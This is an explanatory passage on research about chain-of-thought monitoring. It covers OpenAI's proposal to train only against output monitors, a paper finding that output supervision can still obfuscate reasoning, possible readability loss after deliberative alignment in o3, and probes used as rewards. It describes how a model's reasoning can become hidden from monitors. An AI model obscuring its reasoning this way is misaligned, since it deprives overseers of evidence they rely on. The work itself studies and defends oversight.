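After its 2025 experiment, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see a model's outputs but not its chain of thought. This would preserve the reasoning as evidence that nobody has optimized. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that the proposal is not sufficient by itself and introduces two changes to training that reduce the problem.

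OpenAI has applied some training to the chain of thought. In deliberative alignment, a copy of the model receives written safety rules and reasons about them, and the model then learns to imitate that reasoning without seeing the rules. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning stage didn't see the reasoning. A researcher with access to versions of o3 from before its safety training reported that the reasoning in those versions contained fewer of the strange repeated phrases seen afterward. This is a reason to measure how readable the reasoning is before and after such training, though it doesn't establish that the imitation stage caused the phrases.

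The researchers at Google DeepMind hope that developers across the industry will use their distinction between conflicting and harmless rewards to check a reward for conflicts before a large training run. They do not propose a general ban. Goodfire goes further and deliberately uses probes as rewards, provided no gradient passes through them. It considers its hallucination results an encouraging first sign that developers can train this way and still use the same probes for monitoring.
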